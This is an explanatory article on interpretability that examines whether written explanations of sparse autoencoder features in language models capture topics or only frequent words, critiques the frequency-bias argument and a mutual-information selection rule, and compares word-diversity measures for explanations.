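# Measuring Whether Explanations of Language-Model Features Capture Topics or Only Frequent Words

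## Features, their explanations, and the difference between a word and a topic

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its inner workings are numbers that nobody can read directly, and the field of interpretability tries to put them into terms people understand. One common method splits a model's internal activity into thousands of parts, called features, and attaches a short written explanation, or label, to each. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reprint some of these labels from earlier research, including "Byzantine Empire", which names a subject, and "Something that ends in 'it'", which describes a string of letters. Many labels are harder to classify, because a label can name a subject when its feature tracks a single word, or name a word when its feature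 tracks a subject.

### From tokens to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model represents it as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list, the model's internal activity at that token, depends on the context as well as the token itself, so "border" has a different list in a sentence about flower beds than in one about customs officers.

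Researchers first tried to interpret this activity one neuron, or computing unit, at a time. Most neurons were hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more things than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than their reputation suggests if one looks at what they add to the output. But they also note that few current tools work with neurons, and that most use alternatives such as learned features.

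The standard way to learn features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that takes in the internal activity at one token and tries to rebuild it from a few ingredients. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers at that token, the SAE writes

$$\mathbf{x} \;\approx\; \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of one feature, a fixed list of numbers as long as $\mathbf{x}$. The number $a_i$, which is never negative, is that feature's activation, or its strength at this token. The term $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activations from $\mathbf{x}$. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions, each multiplied by its activation.

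Training makes the rebuilt list as close to the original as possible while keeping nearly all the activations at zero. Some SAEs keep them at zero by penalising the sum of the activations, while others keep only the largest few and set the rest to zero. The full set of $m$ features is called the dictionary, and it is normally much larger than the number of entries in $\mathbf{x}$. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs on the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base, where $\mathbf{x}$ has 4,096 entries and the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 128 on average are active at once. Researchers hope that a feature active so rarely will stand for one recognisable thing.

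An ordinary SAE treats each token separately, and its training objective has no term for the subject of the surrounding passage. It can therefore learn a direction that helps reconstruct the activations at every "the" just as readily as one that helps throughout an article on botany.

### Three forms of explanation

A trained SAE supplies a direction for each feature but doesn't explain what the feature responds to. There are far too many features for people to explain by hand, so language models write most of the explanations. Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024), for example, contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total.

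The most direct kind of explanation is a set of text spans. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model and keeps the short stretches where the feature's activation peaks. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, call this method TopAct, and they keep five spans of at most ten tokens. They also test a refinement, N2G, which blanks out the words in a span that contribute little to the activation. Both methods need text in which the feature is active, and a researcher may not find any. When Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran ten million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in its dictionaries of about 131,000 were never active.

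A list of single words is the second kind. The method Wu and colleagues propose picks ten words from a fixed vocabulary by comparing the feature's direction with the vector the model uses for each word at its output. The method calculates these words from the model's weights, so nobody has necessarily seen the feature activate on any of them.

The third kind is a phrase or sentence in ordinary English. Paulo and colleagues show a language model 32-token passages in which the feature was active, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed below, and ask for a description. One resulting description is "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence." Wu and colleagues also produce a short phrase, but they have GPT-4o-mini write it from the five spans or the ten words and allow it to answer "Cannot Tell".

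A feature's raw explanation is the set of words or spans collected for it, and the summary is the phrase or sentence written from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that skips features and turns the whole of a model's internal activity at a token into prose. A summary can sound broader than the spans it is based on. For one feature in the tables of Wu and colleagues, N2G returned the fragment "Final Fant", from the game series Final Fantasy, four times, and "Metal Gear" once. GPT-4o-mini summarised these as "Video game titles." The summary is true of all five spans, but a reader who saw only the summary would expect a feature about video games in general, and "Metal Gear" is the only evidence for that.

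### What a topic is

Much of the work on feature explanations borrows from topic modelling, an older branch of text analysis in which "topic" has a precise meaning. A topic model is a statistical method for finding the themes in a large collection of documents without anyone labelling them first. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA).

In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary, so every word has a probability and the probabilities add up to one. Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models* gives the example of a genetics topic in which "gene" has probability 0.04, "dna" 0.02 and "genetic" 0.01. Each document mixes topics in its own proportions. Blei's example is an article on how few genes an organism needs to survive, which combines genetics, evolutionary biology and data analysis. Under the model, a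 writer produces each word by drawing a topic according to the article's proportions and then drawing a word from that topic. If half of an article's words came from the genetics topic, and its other topics gave "gene" almost no probability, "gene" would appear about once in fifty words. Fitting the model means inferring, from the words in the documents, the topics and proportions that most plausibly produced them.

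Two consequences also apply to features. A single word does not make a topic, since even the most probable word in Blei's genetics example accounts for only one draw in 25. A word can also belong to more than one topic. In a twenty-topic model of the *Yale Law Journal* that Blei shows, "defendant" is among the top words of a topic with "jury" and "sentencing", and also of a topic with "plaintiff" and "tort". People recognise a topic from the words that appear together in it, which is why researchers usually present one as a list of its ten or fifteen most probable words. Word-list explanations of features look just like these lists.

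Topic models and SAEs are also mathematically similar. In LDA, a document's expected word counts are a weighted sum of topics, much as the equation above is a weighted sum of features. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, build a version of LDA in which each topic is a direction instead of a word distribution. They show that, under certain assumptions, an SAE with a sparsity penalty computes the most probable fit to that model. One assumption is that a document's content is the sum of a great many small contributions. Their derivation concerns embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole document or image. Most SAEs for language models work on single tokens, where the activity changes from word to word, so the result doesn't guarantee that their features will behave like topics.

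### Lexical and topical features

Wu and colleagues published two raw explanations that show the contrast between a word and a topic, which is central to this subject. The first, from TopAct, consists of five spans that all end in "again" but have no topic in common. Two of them are "Echoed through the valley, again" and "Pine View School again". The other three concern a company's technology segment, someone pushing on a ceiling, and the production of compelling content. GPT-4o-mini summarised the spans as repetition of the word "again" in various contexts.

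The second comes from the word-list method and contains no repeated words: "flower; hybrid; border; composition; popular; origin; habits; commonly; divide; fit". Its summary, "Botanical classification and gardening practices", makes some sense because gardeners plant borders, breed hybrids and divide perennials. But without "flower", few readers would guess gardening from "popular", "commonly" and "fit". Wu and colleagues do not present the two as explanations of the same feature, so the pair illustrates two styles of explanation but cannot show that one method found a topic that the other missed.

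A lexical feature responds to particular tokens or fixed phrases whatever the passage is about, while a topical feature responds to a subject across different wordings. Two tests can help distinguish them. The first keeps the subject and changes the words, and the second keeps the word and changes the subject. Wang and colleagues give an example from research on how models reason, where "wait" often marks the point at which a model drops one plan and tries another. A sentence about turning back from a blocked route expresses that change of plan without the word, while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word without the change of plan. A lexical feature for "wait" would be active only on the second sentence, and a feature for the meaning only on the first. Backtracking is more a step in reasoning than a topic, but the tests work the same way. The Byzantine Empire feature that Peng and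 colleagues reprint clearly passes the first test. It activates on a text that mentions Constantinople but never uses the word "Byzantine", and on texts in French and Spanish.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, add that features differ in how long they stay active. In a sentence explaining photosynthesis, they would expect a plant biology feature to stay active throughout, while a plural noun feature would activate at "plants" and then drop off.

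Real dictionaries also contain cases in between. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists several features that are active on the word "Bayesian", each with the five words that activate it most. One has "Ba" in various spellings and is plainly lexical. Another has "Jacobian", "Dirichlet", "bilinear", "piecewise" and "variational", which are different words from higher mathematics. A third has "mathematical", "mathematics" and "math". This last list names a subject, but only through a single word family, and the list alone does not show whether the feature would be active on a page of algebra that never uses the word "mathematics". A subject may also have no single feature to itself. In the SAEs of *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the features related to a subject such as sports, clinical studies or family become active together, and the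 information about the subject is spread across them.

Papers use different terms for topical and lexical features. Wu and colleagues' "discourse" topics and "linguistic patterns" correspond roughly to topical and lexical, respectively, as do Bhalla and colleagues' "semantic" and "syntactic" features.

All these terms describe features, but people usually see only an explanation of a feature. The "again" spans may describe a lexical feature accurately or a broader one poorly. The second possibility would fit the argument by Wu and colleagues that explanation methods suffer from frequency bias, a tendency to return common surface patterns in place of rarer topics.

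This uncertainty matters in practice because people choose features by their labels. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring the insides of models, lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions by the similarity of their explanations to a query. Google DeepMind (2025) released a second set of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, partly so that researchers could audit and debug AI agents, and an auditor who watches a feature for signs of trouble has to trust its label. Accurate labels matter even more for steering, which strengthens or weakens chosen features while a model writes in order to change what it writes. When Wu and colleagues steered a model towards safer answers, they used GPT-4o-mini to pick out 141 safety-related features from their explanations. If some of those labels had described a subject while the features followed one word, the intervention would have strengthened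 the word rather than the subject.

### Three questions for any measure

Measuring whether an explanation captures a topic or only frequent words requires answering three questions, and a good answer to one gives little information about the others.

Whether the words are varied is the easiest of the three questions to compute, since it needs only the raw explanation. The "again" spans fail this test and the gardening list passes. A check on the summary can miss repetition completely. When GPT-4o-mini was asked in a separate step whether the spans fitted their summary, it gave the "again" explanation its highest mark, since the summary was accurate and the repetition did not count against it.

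The instructions that Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini include two examples of how to judge whether the words in a list belong together. The first lists years between 1939 and 1945, and the sample answer is the Second World War. The second lists seven years scattered from 1840 to 2018, and the sample answer is "Cannot Tell". Neither list repeats itself much, but only the first has a theme. In practice, the summarising model does not always answer "Cannot Tell" when a theme is hard to find. Another of the published word lists is "draft, injuries, injury, concerns, concern, Jewish, happening, icon, strategies, graphic", and its summary speaks of injuries and their representation "in the context of Jewish communities or cultural icons". It is hard to see a topic in that list, and the summary seems only to fit unrelated words into one sentence.

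A list of words can be varied and coherent but still not match what the feature responds to, and studying the list alone won't reveal the mismatch. The gardening list came from comparing directions, so the only way to find out whether its feature responds to the topic of gardening is to check the feature's activity on text. Useful checks include whether it is active in a passage on pruning roses that uses none of the ten words, and whether it is inactive when "border" appears in a news report about customs checks.

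## Why explanations repeat frequent words, and how other words can be chosen

TopAct found the "again" spans by searching text, while the word-list method of Wu and colleagues produced the gardening list by searching a vocabulary. The survey by Shu and colleagues describes two procedures of each kind, and how repetitive an explanation looks depends heavily on which of the four produced it.

### Searching text

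Wu and colleagues produced TopAct explanations by running 12 million tokens of held-out prompts through Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chatbot model. From each prompt they took only the span where the feature's activation was highest, so that no single prompt could fill the list. The lists are still repetitive. For one feature, all five spans contain the words "Provide step". For another, two of the five read "Discuss the impact of social media on", and the other three are close variants.

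Ranking passages by activation strength encourages this. A feature's activation depends on a token and its context, so passages with nearly the same wording tend to have nearly the same activation and usually rank close together. The text used by Wu and colleagues also contributes, because chatbot instructions often have stock openings. Although they removed duplicate prompts, different prompts can still begin alike. A feature for the whole subject of social media could therefore have five versions of one essay question as its top-ranked passages.

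Neuron to Graph (N2G) starts from similar passages and cuts them down. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, designed it for single neurons, and their version has four steps:

1. Find the token where the neuron is most active. Starting from that token alone, add back the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half its original value.
2. Replace each remaining token with padding and measure how far the activation falls. Tokens that make little difference become blanks.
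3. Ask a small language model, DistilBERT, for likely substitutes for the important tokens, and keep every new version that retains at least half the activation.
4. Merge the results into a graph of token patterns, which can then predict where the neuron will be active in new text.

Only the third step could widen a phrase into a topic, since DistilBERT might propose "shrub" in place of "flower". In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a team at OpenAI adapted N2G to SAE features, but the procedure they describe only shortens the passages and inserts blanks, without substituting words. Wu and colleagues likewise mention only the masking. The OpenAI team's version does help with variety, because it starts from a random sample of the passages where a feature was active instead of those where it was most active.

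The first step can remove a topic from the explanation. Suppose a feature has activation 10 on "border" in an article about flower beds, and activation 6 on "border" with no context. Because 6 is more than half of 10, N2G keeps only that word, and the explanation omits the gardening context that raised the activation from 6 to 10.

Wu and colleagues report a case of N2G narrowing an explanation. For one feature, TopAct returned spans including "Prior to Chomsky's work," and "Reference [2]: Before the GPS," with the summary "referring related works". N2G cut the second span to "Before" and "GPS" with a blank between them. They object that this changes the meaning and focuses on trivial patterns. But N2G removes words because the activation hardly depends on them. If "Reference [2]" made little difference, the feature may respond to words for "earlier than", and the trimmed spans would then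 describe it better than the summary does.

Foote and colleagues tested how well the token patterns predict the activity of every neuron in a six-layer model, using held-out passages. They scored each graph by F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that the graph predicted. The average F1 fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A lookup table of activating tokens did worse throughout, falling from 0.53 to 0.27. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons in later layers responding more often to abstract concepts, which many different tokens can express. They suggest matching tokens by meaning to address this.

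The OpenAI team also wrote that N2G "is only able to capture very simple patterns", and they used it because it needed little compute. Wu and colleagues cite the same paper for the view that extracted spans are too trivial to explain complex behaviour. However, the OpenAI remark describes a limit of N2G and does not establish whether the features themselves are simple. Some researchers want such simple patterns. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes N2G as a tool to "mine frequent patterns", which a language model, Gemini-3-Pro, then turns into labels of three to six words.

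### Searching a vocabulary

The simplest alternative is vocabulary projection. At its output, a language model holds a vector $\mathbf{v}_w$ for each word $w$ and scores the word by multiplying this vector with the final internal activity. Vocabulary projection puts a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$ in place of the activity, computes

$$s_w = \mathbf{v}_w \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

for every word, and lists the words with the highest scores.

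Every feature gets a list, which is a large practical advantage. Wu and colleagues report TopAct's success rate both for the features that were active in their held-out text and for the whole dictionary. The ratio of the two rates implies that only about 39% of the features were active in that text, so TopAct and N2G had no activations from which to explain the rest.

One weakness of the scores is that $s_w$ grows with the length of $\mathbf{v}_w$ as well as with how closely its direction matches that of the feature's vector, so a word with a long vector can score highly for many features. Shu and colleagues note that frequent words tend to have long vectors, so frequency can distort a word list as well as a list of spans.

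The score's other weakness is that a word's output vector describes what makes the model write that word, while a feature's activation depends on what the model has read. Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments at layer 8 of 32, so 24 more layers transform the activity before it reaches the output. Their SAE uses the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild the activity, which gives some basis for the comparison but doesn't guarantee that it is valid.

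### The argument for frequency bias

Wu and colleagues believe that the repetition in TopAct and N2G has a deeper cause than the ranking of spans. Their argument begins with a model of how text arises, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues introduced in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015). In this model a writer has a discourse vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. At each word the discourse vector moves by a small random step,

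$$\mathbf{c}_n = \mathbf{c}_{n-1} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_n ,$$

and the writer then picks the next word $x_n$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\mathbf{v}_{x_n}\cdot\mathbf{c}_n)$. Words whose vectors point the same way as the current discourse vector are the likeliest.

The discourse vector at word $n$ is the starting vector $\mathbf{c}_0$ plus all the steps so far. Putting this sum into the probability of a text $X$ of $N$ words, and leaving out the constants and the sums that make the word probabilities add up to one, gives

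$$\log p(X) \;\approx\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{v}_{x_n}\cdot\mathbf{c}_0 \;+\; \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{v}_{x_n}\cdot\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i \;-\; \sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma} ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the typical size of a step. The first sum measures how well the words fit the starting topic. The second measures how well each word fits the steps taken up to that point, and the third makes large steps improbable.

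Wu and colleagues identify $\mathbf{c}_0$ with the topic of the text and the steps $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_n$ with "linguistic patterns". A text has one $\mathbf{c}_0$ and $N$ steps, so they conclude that linguistic patterns outnumber topics $N$ to 1. Their prompts average 178 tokens, which would make the ratio 178 to 1. They add that an SAE rebuilds each token separately, so nothing in its training isolates what all the words share. A feature may therefore mix the topic with linguistic patterns, and a search for activating text will mostly find the patterns because they are more numerous.

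### What the steps stand for

In the original model, the coordinates of the discourse vector represent what is being talked about, and each step changes the vector only slightly, so neighbouring words have similar discourses. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) describes the discourse vector as the topic of the text at a given position. A step is then a small change of topic, such as the move from pruning roses to treating their diseases. The idea that steps correspond to linguistic patterns, such as commas, stock phrases or the word "again", does not come from this model.

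The expansion supports this reading. A step stays in the discourse vector once the writer has taken it, so $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_1$ influences all $N$ words, just as $\mathbf{c}_0$ does. Wu and colleagues print a version that multiplies each step only by the word at the same position, which makes it look as if a step affects only one word. Working through the model gives the indices above, with every word multiplied by all the steps before it.

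Researchers had to extend this family of models to account for grammar or very common words. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings* (Arora, Liang and Ma, 2017) added terms that let any word occur out of context and give words like "and" a high probability whatever the topic. Some topic models built on SAEs keep a background word distribution for the same purpose. The 2019 paper introduced an extended model to handle syntax. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), which Wu and colleagues also cite, uses a single discourse vector for a whole window of words. That version has no steps within the window, so the ratio of steps to topics would be zero to one, even though the text is the same.

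### What counting terms leaves out

Even if the steps did stand for surface patterns, their number would be a poor measure of their importance, because the steps are small and point in random directions, so they partly cancel. If each step is 1% as long as $\mathbf{c}_0$, then after 178 steps the discourse vector will have drifted by about $0.01\times\sqrt{178}\approx 0.13$, or 13% of the length of $\mathbf{c}_0$. The topic also appears in the equation $N$ times, since the first sum multiplies $\mathbf{c}_0$ by each of the $N$ words.

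An SAE minimises the squared error in rebuilding the model's activity, summed over tokens, rather than fitting the probability of a text. If the features active at a token point in roughly unrelated directions, leaving out one with activation $a$ raises the error there by about $a^2$. Including a topical feature with activation 1 at each of 178 tokens therefore reduces the total error by about 178. A lexical feature active at one token reduces it by about 100 if its activation is 10, and by about 400 if its activation is 20. Which feature reduces the error more depends on how strong its activations are and how many tokens they cover, and topical features cover more tokens.

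A better reason to expect lexical features is the limit on how many features can be active at once. The SAE that Wu and colleagues trained keeps only the 20 largest activations at each token. If 20 token-specific features are stronger than the topical one at every token, the topical one is never kept, however long the passage stays on its subject. The OpenAI team's results are compatible with this. As they allowed more features to be active at once, explanations made of token patterns became less accurate. The SAEs also became better at recovering known concepts from 61 classification datasets, until too many features were active and the trend no longer held.

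Frequency can also bias a search for activating text if the rarer text doesn't produce clearly higher activations, a condition that the argument leaves out. Suppose a feature is active on one stock phrase and on varied passages about a subject, with the same spread of activations on both, and the phrase is 100 times as common. Each of the five strongest spans then has a 100 in 101 chance of containing the phrase, and the chance that all five do is about 95%. This is the frequency bias that Wu and colleagues describe. But TopAct ranks by strength, so varied passages with clearly higher activations would fill the list despite being rare.

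The case for frequency bias is therefore weaker than it seems from the ratio of $N$ to 1. SAEs trained on separate tokens plausibly favour lexical features, and searching for the strongest spans plausibly exaggerates this tendency, but the expansion of $\log p(X)$ proves neither. The two problems would also need different fixes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs they explain have this bias and that their method does not change the SAEs, so it can only correct the search.

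### Choosing words by mutual information

The method Wu and colleagues propose uses the same scores as vocabulary projection but corrects them for words that fit every feature. They begin with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the concept that a feature encodes and $V'$ a set of ten words. The aim is the set with the largest

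$$\mathrm{MI}(V';C) = H(C) - H(C\mid V') ,$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the concept beforehand and $H(C\mid V')$ is what remains once the words are known. Since $H(C)$ does not depend on the words, Wu and colleagues drop it and minimise the second term. They then assume that the concept is almost certainly the one in the feature's own direction $\mathbf{d}$, which reduces the task to maximising

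$$\sum_{w\in V'} p(w\mid \mathbf{d})\,\log p(\mathbf{d}\mid w) .$$

Both probabilities come from the scores by the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

$$p(w\mid \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{d})}{\sum_{u}\exp(\mathbf{v}_u\cdot\mathbf{d})} , \qquad p(\mathbf{d}\mid w) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)} .$$

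The two probabilities have the same numerator. The first divides it by a total over all words $u$ and measures how relevant the word is to this feature. The second divides it by a total over all $m$ features and measures how specific the word is to this feature.

The second probability, $p(\mathbf{d}\mid w)$, can separate words that vocabulary projection ranks equally. Suppose "the" and "perennial" both score 5 with a gardening feature in a dictionary of 65,536 features, the size Wu and colleagues use. Suppose also that "the" scores 5 with every other feature, while "perennial" scores 0 with the rest. Vocabulary projection ranks the two words equally, and they have the same $p(w\mid\mathbf{d})$. But $p(\mathbf{d}\mid w)$ is 1/65,536, or about 0.000015, for "the" and about 0.0023 for "perennial", some 148 times as high, so the rule ranks "perennial" higher.

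Search engines have long used a similar correction called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) to find the words that characterise a document. Each word's score is its frequency in the document multiplied by $\log(D/D_w)$, where $D$ is the number of documents in the collection and $D_w$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document scores zero however often it appears, because $\log 1 = 0$. Wu and colleagues note that TF-IDF can be derived from the same mutual-information objective, a result they credit to Akiko Aizawa.

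In this correspondence, features take the place of documents, and term frequency corresponds to $p(w\mid\mathbf{d})$. Someone who knew only that a document contained the word $w$ would give each of the $D_w$ documents that contain it a probability of $1/D_w$, which corresponds to $p(\mathbf{d}\mid w)$. Wu and colleagues do not use TF-IDF directly because it relies on assumptions about how words are distributed over documents, and a feature's direction contains no word counts.

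### The missing prior

The logarithm in TF-IDF can be written as $\log(1/D_w) + \log D$. The second term accounts for how improbable each document is before the word is known. The rule of Wu and colleagues, as printed, has a counterpart only to the first term.

With this omission, every term in the printed sum is zero or negative, because a probability is never greater than one and so its logarithm is never positive. The largest sum therefore comes from the terms closest to zero, and a word's term gets close to zero most easily when the word has almost no connection with the feature.

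The table shows this calculation for two words, using natural logarithms and 65,536 features. The relevant word has a probability of 0.01 given the feature and makes the feature about 66 times as probable. The irrelevant word has a probability of 0.00001 and leaves the feature's probability unchanged at 1/65,536.

| | $p(w\mid\mathbf{d})$ | $p(\mathbf{d}\mid w)$ | Printed rule | With $\log 65{,}536$ added |
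|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant word | 0.01 | 0.001 | −0.069 | 0.042 |
| Irrelevant word | 0.00001 | 1/65,536 | −0.0001 | 0 |

The printed rule chooses the irrelevant word. For the relevant word to win, it would have to identify the feature with a probability of about 0.989. Adding the prior term inside the logarithm, so that each word's score becomes

$$p(w\mid\mathbf{d})\,\log\frac{p(\mathbf{d}\mid w)}{p(\mathbf{d})} \quad\text{with}\quad p(\mathbf{d}) = \frac{1}{m} ,$$

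puts the words in the right order.

The error comes from dropping $H(C)$, which Wu and colleagues could do safely only if the word probabilities added up to one. The probabilities of ten selected words don't. A relevant list might have a total probability of 0.1 and an irrelevant list 0.0001, and the negative terms shrink toward zero along with the total. The later assumption that the concept is almost certainly $\mathbf{d}$ is also hard to reconcile with the use of mutual information and with the softmax for $p(\mathbf{d}\mid w)$, which divides its probability among all 65,536 features. If the concept were certain beforehand, no word could provide information about it, and the mutual information would be zero.

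The published lists do not look like the output of the printed rule, which would pick words unrelated to the feature. One list contains "detect", "security", "detective", "crime" and "criminal", which share a topic. The program that produced the lists probably ranks words differently, perhaps with the prior term included. Wu and colleagues promised to release their code once the paper was accepted. The paper has since appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but its listing there has no link to code. The survey by Shu and colleagues, which shares two authors with the paper, also gives the rule without the prior. Anyone who reimplements the method from either text would need to add the prior.

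Even the corrected rule still somewhat favors general words, because the score is proportional to a word's relevance but only to the logarithm of its specificity. A word with $p(w\mid\mathbf{d})=0.01$ that doubles the probability of the feature scores $0.01\times\log 2\approx 0.0069$. A word with $p(w\mid\mathbf{d})=0.001$ that makes the feature 655 times as probable scores slightly less, about 0.0065. An effect like this may explain why "stake" and "composition" each appear in three of the 21 word lists in the paper's appendix, under summaries as different as music education and energy infrastructure.

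### Where the variety comes from

Wu and colleagues present varied words as a sign that their method has captured a feature's topic. But the rule scores each word separately and adds up the scores, so the best set of ten is the ten words with the highest individual scores. It doesn't lower the score of "detected" when "detect" is already on the list.

The published lists contain such families of words. One list begins "detect, detective, detected" and ends with "detection", so four of its ten words share a stem. Another has "construction", "construct" and "constructed" as well as "claim" and "claims", which together make up half the list. A rule that measured how informative all ten words are together would give very little weight to the second member of a family, since it adds almost nothing to the first.

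A word list can't repeat a word, except in variant spellings, because each word occurs only once in the vocabulary. "Again" can therefore take only one place in a list, whereas it can fill all five places in a TopAct explanation. If a feature responded only to "again", the method would still return ten different words, and the other nine would be those with the next-highest scores. Because words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, those nine might well seem to share a theme. GPT-4o-mini summarised one published list, "previously; suddenly; repeated; history; once; initially; nearest; already; normally; originally", as temporal concepts in narratives, but the list could equally be a set of words with vectors similar to that of a single adverb.

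The words' scores would help to separate these cases, but Wu and colleagues publish only the words. If the first word had a probability of 0.6 and the next had 0.01, the list would effectively describe only the first word. Ten similar probabilities would be better evidence of a shared subject.

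## Measuring word diversity within one explanation

Wu and colleagues claim that their method describes topics with more diverse words than TopAct and N2G do, but they support this with tables of examples and don't report a measure of diversity. The examples in their main table come from explanations that GPT-4o-mini gave its highest score, so they don't show how varied the explanations are across the whole dictionary. A diversity score for each explanation would let readers compare the methods this way, but several measures exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same list of words.

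Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "diversity". *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits it into variety, balance and disparity, following a scheme Stirling proposed in 2007. For a single explanation, variety is the number of different words, balance is how evenly the entries are spread across those words, and disparity is how far apart the words are in meaning.

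### Counting distinct words

The simplest measure of variety is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. ("Token" here means any occurrence of a word, not a piece of text that a model processes.)

One of the published N2G explanations reads "CSV; CSV; CSV; CSV; csv", and its last entry includes a marker where N2G blanked out some text. If we ignore case and the marker, the list has one distinct word out of five, so its ratio is 0.2, the lowest possible for five entries. A program that treats "csv" as a separate word would report 0.4. If it also counted the marker as a word, it would report 0.5, for three distinct words out of six.

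Cleaning the text matters even more for lists of vocabulary entries. In one experiment, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* trains its SAE directly on Gemma 2's output vectors, so each feature comes with a list of the vocabulary entries that activate it most. Ignoring case, one of the "Bayesian" lists mentioned earlier, "Ba, ba, Ba, Ba, Ba", scores 0.2, and another, which begins "Jacobian, Dirichlet, bilinear", scores 1.0. But the five "Ba" entries are separate items in the vocabulary, and those that look identical in print presumably differ in some invisible way, such as a leading space. A program that compares entries without cleaning them would give both lists 1.0.

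Spans are harder to score because most of their words are context. The five "again" spans contain 25 words, of which 19 are different, so their ratio is fairly high at 0.76. A related measure, distinct-n, applies the same ratio to runs of n consecutive words. It is good at detecting stock phrases. The five TopAct spans about the impact of social media contain 36 pairs of neighbouring words, of which only 14 are different, so their distinct-2 score is 0.39. The "again" spans contain 20 pairs, all different, so they score 1. Distinct-2 therefore doesn't detect repetition when one word recurs among changing neighbours.

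Counting only the last word of each span solves this problem for the "again" spans, whose score falls to 0.2. The choice has some basis, since Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that the last few words of a span should be the most closely related to the feature. But a low score does not rule out a topic. In another TopAct explanation, three spans end in "food" and two in "drink", which gives a score of 0.4, yet all five are about secretly tampering with what someone eats or drinks.

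### Counting how evenly words occur

The type-token ratio doesn't measure how evenly a list is divided among its distinct entries. In N2G's video game list, four of the five spans are "Final Fant". Another N2G list has "what's up" three times and "what's going on" twice. If each span counts as one entry, both lists have two distinct entries out of five and score 0.4, although a single phrase makes up more of the first list.

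Shannon entropy separates them. If $p_w$ is the share of entries that are $w$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w .$$

The entropy is zero when all entries are the same, as in the "CSV" list, and reaches its maximum of $\log_2 n$ when all $n$ entries differ. It is 0.72 bits for the video game list and 0.97 bits for the greetings list. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of entries, which is easier to interpret. This number is about 1.6 for the video games and just under 2 for the greetings.

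This entropy describes the words in an explanation, whereas the token entropy in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes the tokens on which a feature is active.

### Merging word families

Both measures count "construct" and "constructed" as different words. For example, Wu and colleagues published the word list "prep; construction; construct; constructed; input; journal; action; claim; running; claims", summarised as project management and documentation. Counted by exact form, the list has ten different words and scores 1.0. Merging the three "construct" words and the two "claim" words leaves seven word families, which gives a score of 0.7 and an effective number of 6.3.

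The result depends on the tool used to merge words. A lemmatiser that only undoes inflection turns "constructed" into "construct" and "claims" into "claim" but leaves the noun "construction" unchanged, so the result is 0.8. A stemmer, which cuts off endings by rule, also merges "construction", which lowers the result to 0.7. But stemmers can merge too much or too little. The widely used Porter stemmer, for example, reduces "universe" and "university" to the same stem but keeps "crime" and "criminal" separate.

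Merging word families lowers the score most for lists made of variants of one word. Another of the "Bayesian" features has the list "mathematical, Mathematical, mathematics, math, Mathematical". Ignoring only case gives a score of 0.6, while counting all five entries as one family gives 0.2.

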